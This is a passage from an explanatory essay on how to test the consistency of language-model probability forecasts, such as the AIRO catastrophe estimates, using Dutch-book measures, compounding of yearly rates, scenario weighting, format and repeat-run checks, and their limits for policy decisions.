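*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines many such rules into one measure. The measure is the largest profit an imaginary trader could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would land in one range, 38.3% for the neighboring range, and 81.7% for the two ranges combined. The trader buys the first two bets and sells the third. With a third of a dollar staked on each, the trader makes about 1.1 cents in every outcome.

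Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. But the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so contradictions seem to be a sign of weaker forecasting.

Like the Brier score, this measure is insensitive to large relative errors in small probabilities. Suppose a model gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a catastrophe from any cause a 0.05% chance. At least one of those numbers must be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 or more, yet the guaranteed profit is only 0.025 cents per dollar, about an eighth of the average for the most coherent model. For catastrophes, evaluators should compare ratios or log odds instead.

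### Yearly rates and longer periods

If an event has the same chance p in every year, independently of other years, its chance over n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

so 1% a year gives 9.6% over ten years. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides a realistic case. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If those rates stayed constant, the ten-year figures would have to be 3.0% and 14%. A forecaster who gave 0.3% for both one year and ten would pass the deadline check but would be ignoring nine years of risk.

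Risks can change over time, so a forecast that departs from the formula isn't necessarily wrong. But working backward shows what the forecaster must believe. AIRO's medians imply roughly these risks per year:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| September 2027 to 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.10% |
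| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.10% |

The forecasts in the first column make sense if AI becomes much more dangerous after 2027 and safer after 2050. Those in the second are harder to defend because they imply that the yearly risk from nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else will rise sixfold after September 2027 and then fall by almost half.

The sixfold jump may have innocent explanations. A war that starts in the tenth month might not kill 10% of humanity by the twelfth, which would lower the first figure. AI might also make wars and epidemics more likely without being their immediate cause. Subtracting one median from another gives only an approximate result, because each median may come from a different model. Still, the jump is large enough that it would be useful for the institute to ask the models to explain it, or to ask them directly for the risk in each period.

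### Scenarios

A forecast must also equal the average of the forecasts for each possible scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. The expert panel put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall. If these were the only two scenarios, the experts would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance. The same calculation gives 24% for the 2030 estimates (0.08%, 1% and 0.3%) and 38% for the 2100 estimates (2%, 10% and 5%).

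Both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so all three weights should be equal. They are fairly close, given that medians don't have to follow the rule exactly and progress could also fall between slow and rapid.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent with each other. For example, a model might read a log of a machine's symptoms and then estimate, in separate conversations, the chance of some outcome, the chance of each possible fault, and the chance of the outcome given each fault. The first estimate should equal the average of the last set, weighted by the chance of each fault. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates differed from these weighted averages by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap in log odds more than four times as large as GPT-6.1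 Sol's.

These results are weak evidence about small probabilities, because Potash used only questions whose correct answers were between 10% and 90%. If gaps of 1.5 percentage points also occurred near zero, they would be about three times the size of AIRO's 0.47% estimate for 2030. If the gap instead stayed the same in log odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap of 0.08 would change that estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points. A version of the test with rarer faults would show which of these is closer to the truth.

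### Formats and repeated runs

The wording of a question shouldn't affect the answer either. A probability of 0.47% is the same as odds of about 1 in 213, and 0.01% is 1 in 10,000. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds rather than percentages, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for models' forecasts of catastrophe. Researchers could easily test this by asking each AIRO model for a percentage and for "1 in N", many times each in separate conversations, and taking the ratio of the medians.

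Models are also sensitive to other changes in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B tenfold. Adding a real news headline about the company also made the model's forecasts much less coherent. This might matter for AIRO, whose models read news before they answer.

A model should also give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Kauk asked each model the same question five times. Differences between models and settings accounted for only 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs. Given the spread between models, this suggests that one model's answers typically varied by around 4 percentage points from run to run, on a question where the median answer was 10%. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about 1.8 points.

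Small changes on the dashboard are therefore hard to interpret. The estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6% in the launch post and less than 5% in Harford's article, published in October. The difference could be due to news, a change of models or random variation. If the institute published several runs per model each week, readers could tell whether a change was larger than the usual variation.

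Some contradictions remain even when a model is asked repeatedly. Potash separated random variation from persistent inconsistency by rewording the questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's were mostly random, while Gemini's often remained across different wordings.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, the first 0.001%, the second 0.1% and the third 2%. Their ten-year forecasts are then 0.01%, 1.0% and 18%. If each follows the rules of probability and gives the same answers in every format, all three pass every check above, although at least two are badly wrong. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the first over the third by a factor of only 1.2.

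A forecaster who calls every catastrophe impossible is perfectly consistent. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a model that is certain all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. This can also happen in practice. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models looked more coherent at least partly because their answers had become "confidently degenerate". Any report on consistency should therefore also show how spread out the forecasts are.

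Consistency and accuracy were only loosely connected in Yuan and colleagues' study. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. Their trained model left some contradictions in place and improved the score by 9.3%. Most of that gain depended on letting it read the reasoning behind each forecast.

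Potash, who knew the correct probabilities, found that large gaps between a model's answers were a useful warning of error. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log odds, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. Even when the gap was below 0.1, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41, roughly equivalent to answering 50% when the correct probability is between 55% and 60%.

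Smaller disasters allow a partial check of the models' forecasts against outcomes. Harford notes that AIRO also covers losses as small as a thousand lives, which we can observe and which might tell us something about larger risks. If the models forecast such incidents well, we should trust them somewhat more. But how often incidents reach catastrophic size depends on the shape of the tail. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 1, one in 800,000 incidents that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least 800 million. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be about one in 900. A good forecasting record on the smaller incidents could not show which exponent is right.

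### Whether to use the numbers

Supporters mainly value how many questions models can answer. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while anyone can immediately ask an AI forecaster about any policy. AIRO collects forecasts for many deadlines and thresholds every week, which would exhaust a human panel. Even if the estimates are too high or too low, supporters might hope that changes in them reveal something about which events or policies matter.

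In AIRO's conditional forecasts, for example, the models expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to be 176 in March 2027. When each model instead assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the ensemble's estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Slowing AI progress wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor. For example, a race between companies might raise both the scores and the risk, and the race might continue even if the scores were held down. Alexander discusses this difference between conditional and causal forecasts, and suggests that researchers could test causal forecasts by replaying games of Freeciv with one change. He also suggests that models could consider many more combinations of circumstances than people can, but the experts he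 spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past technologies and accidents provide no evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Without a relevant class of past cases, it concludes, a quantitative estimate lacks the justification that policymakers need. This is a strong objection to treating 0.47% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high.

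Harford doubts that trading estimates of doom is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would not have known what to build. Some people who think the risk is very high also dislike single figures. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, suggests instead asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

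How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a tenth. Using AIRO's estimate of 0.47% and counting only 800 million deaths per catastrophe, we would expect the policy to save 376,000 lives on average. At $2.2 million per life, that is worth about $830 billion. If the policy cost $10 billion, it would be worthwhile even if AIRO's estimate were 80 times too high. If it cost $600 billion, it would be worthwhile at 0.47% but not at the expert panel's 0.3%, and we can't determine which figure is closer to the truth using any of the checks above. The assumed reduction of a tenth would be at least as hard to verify.
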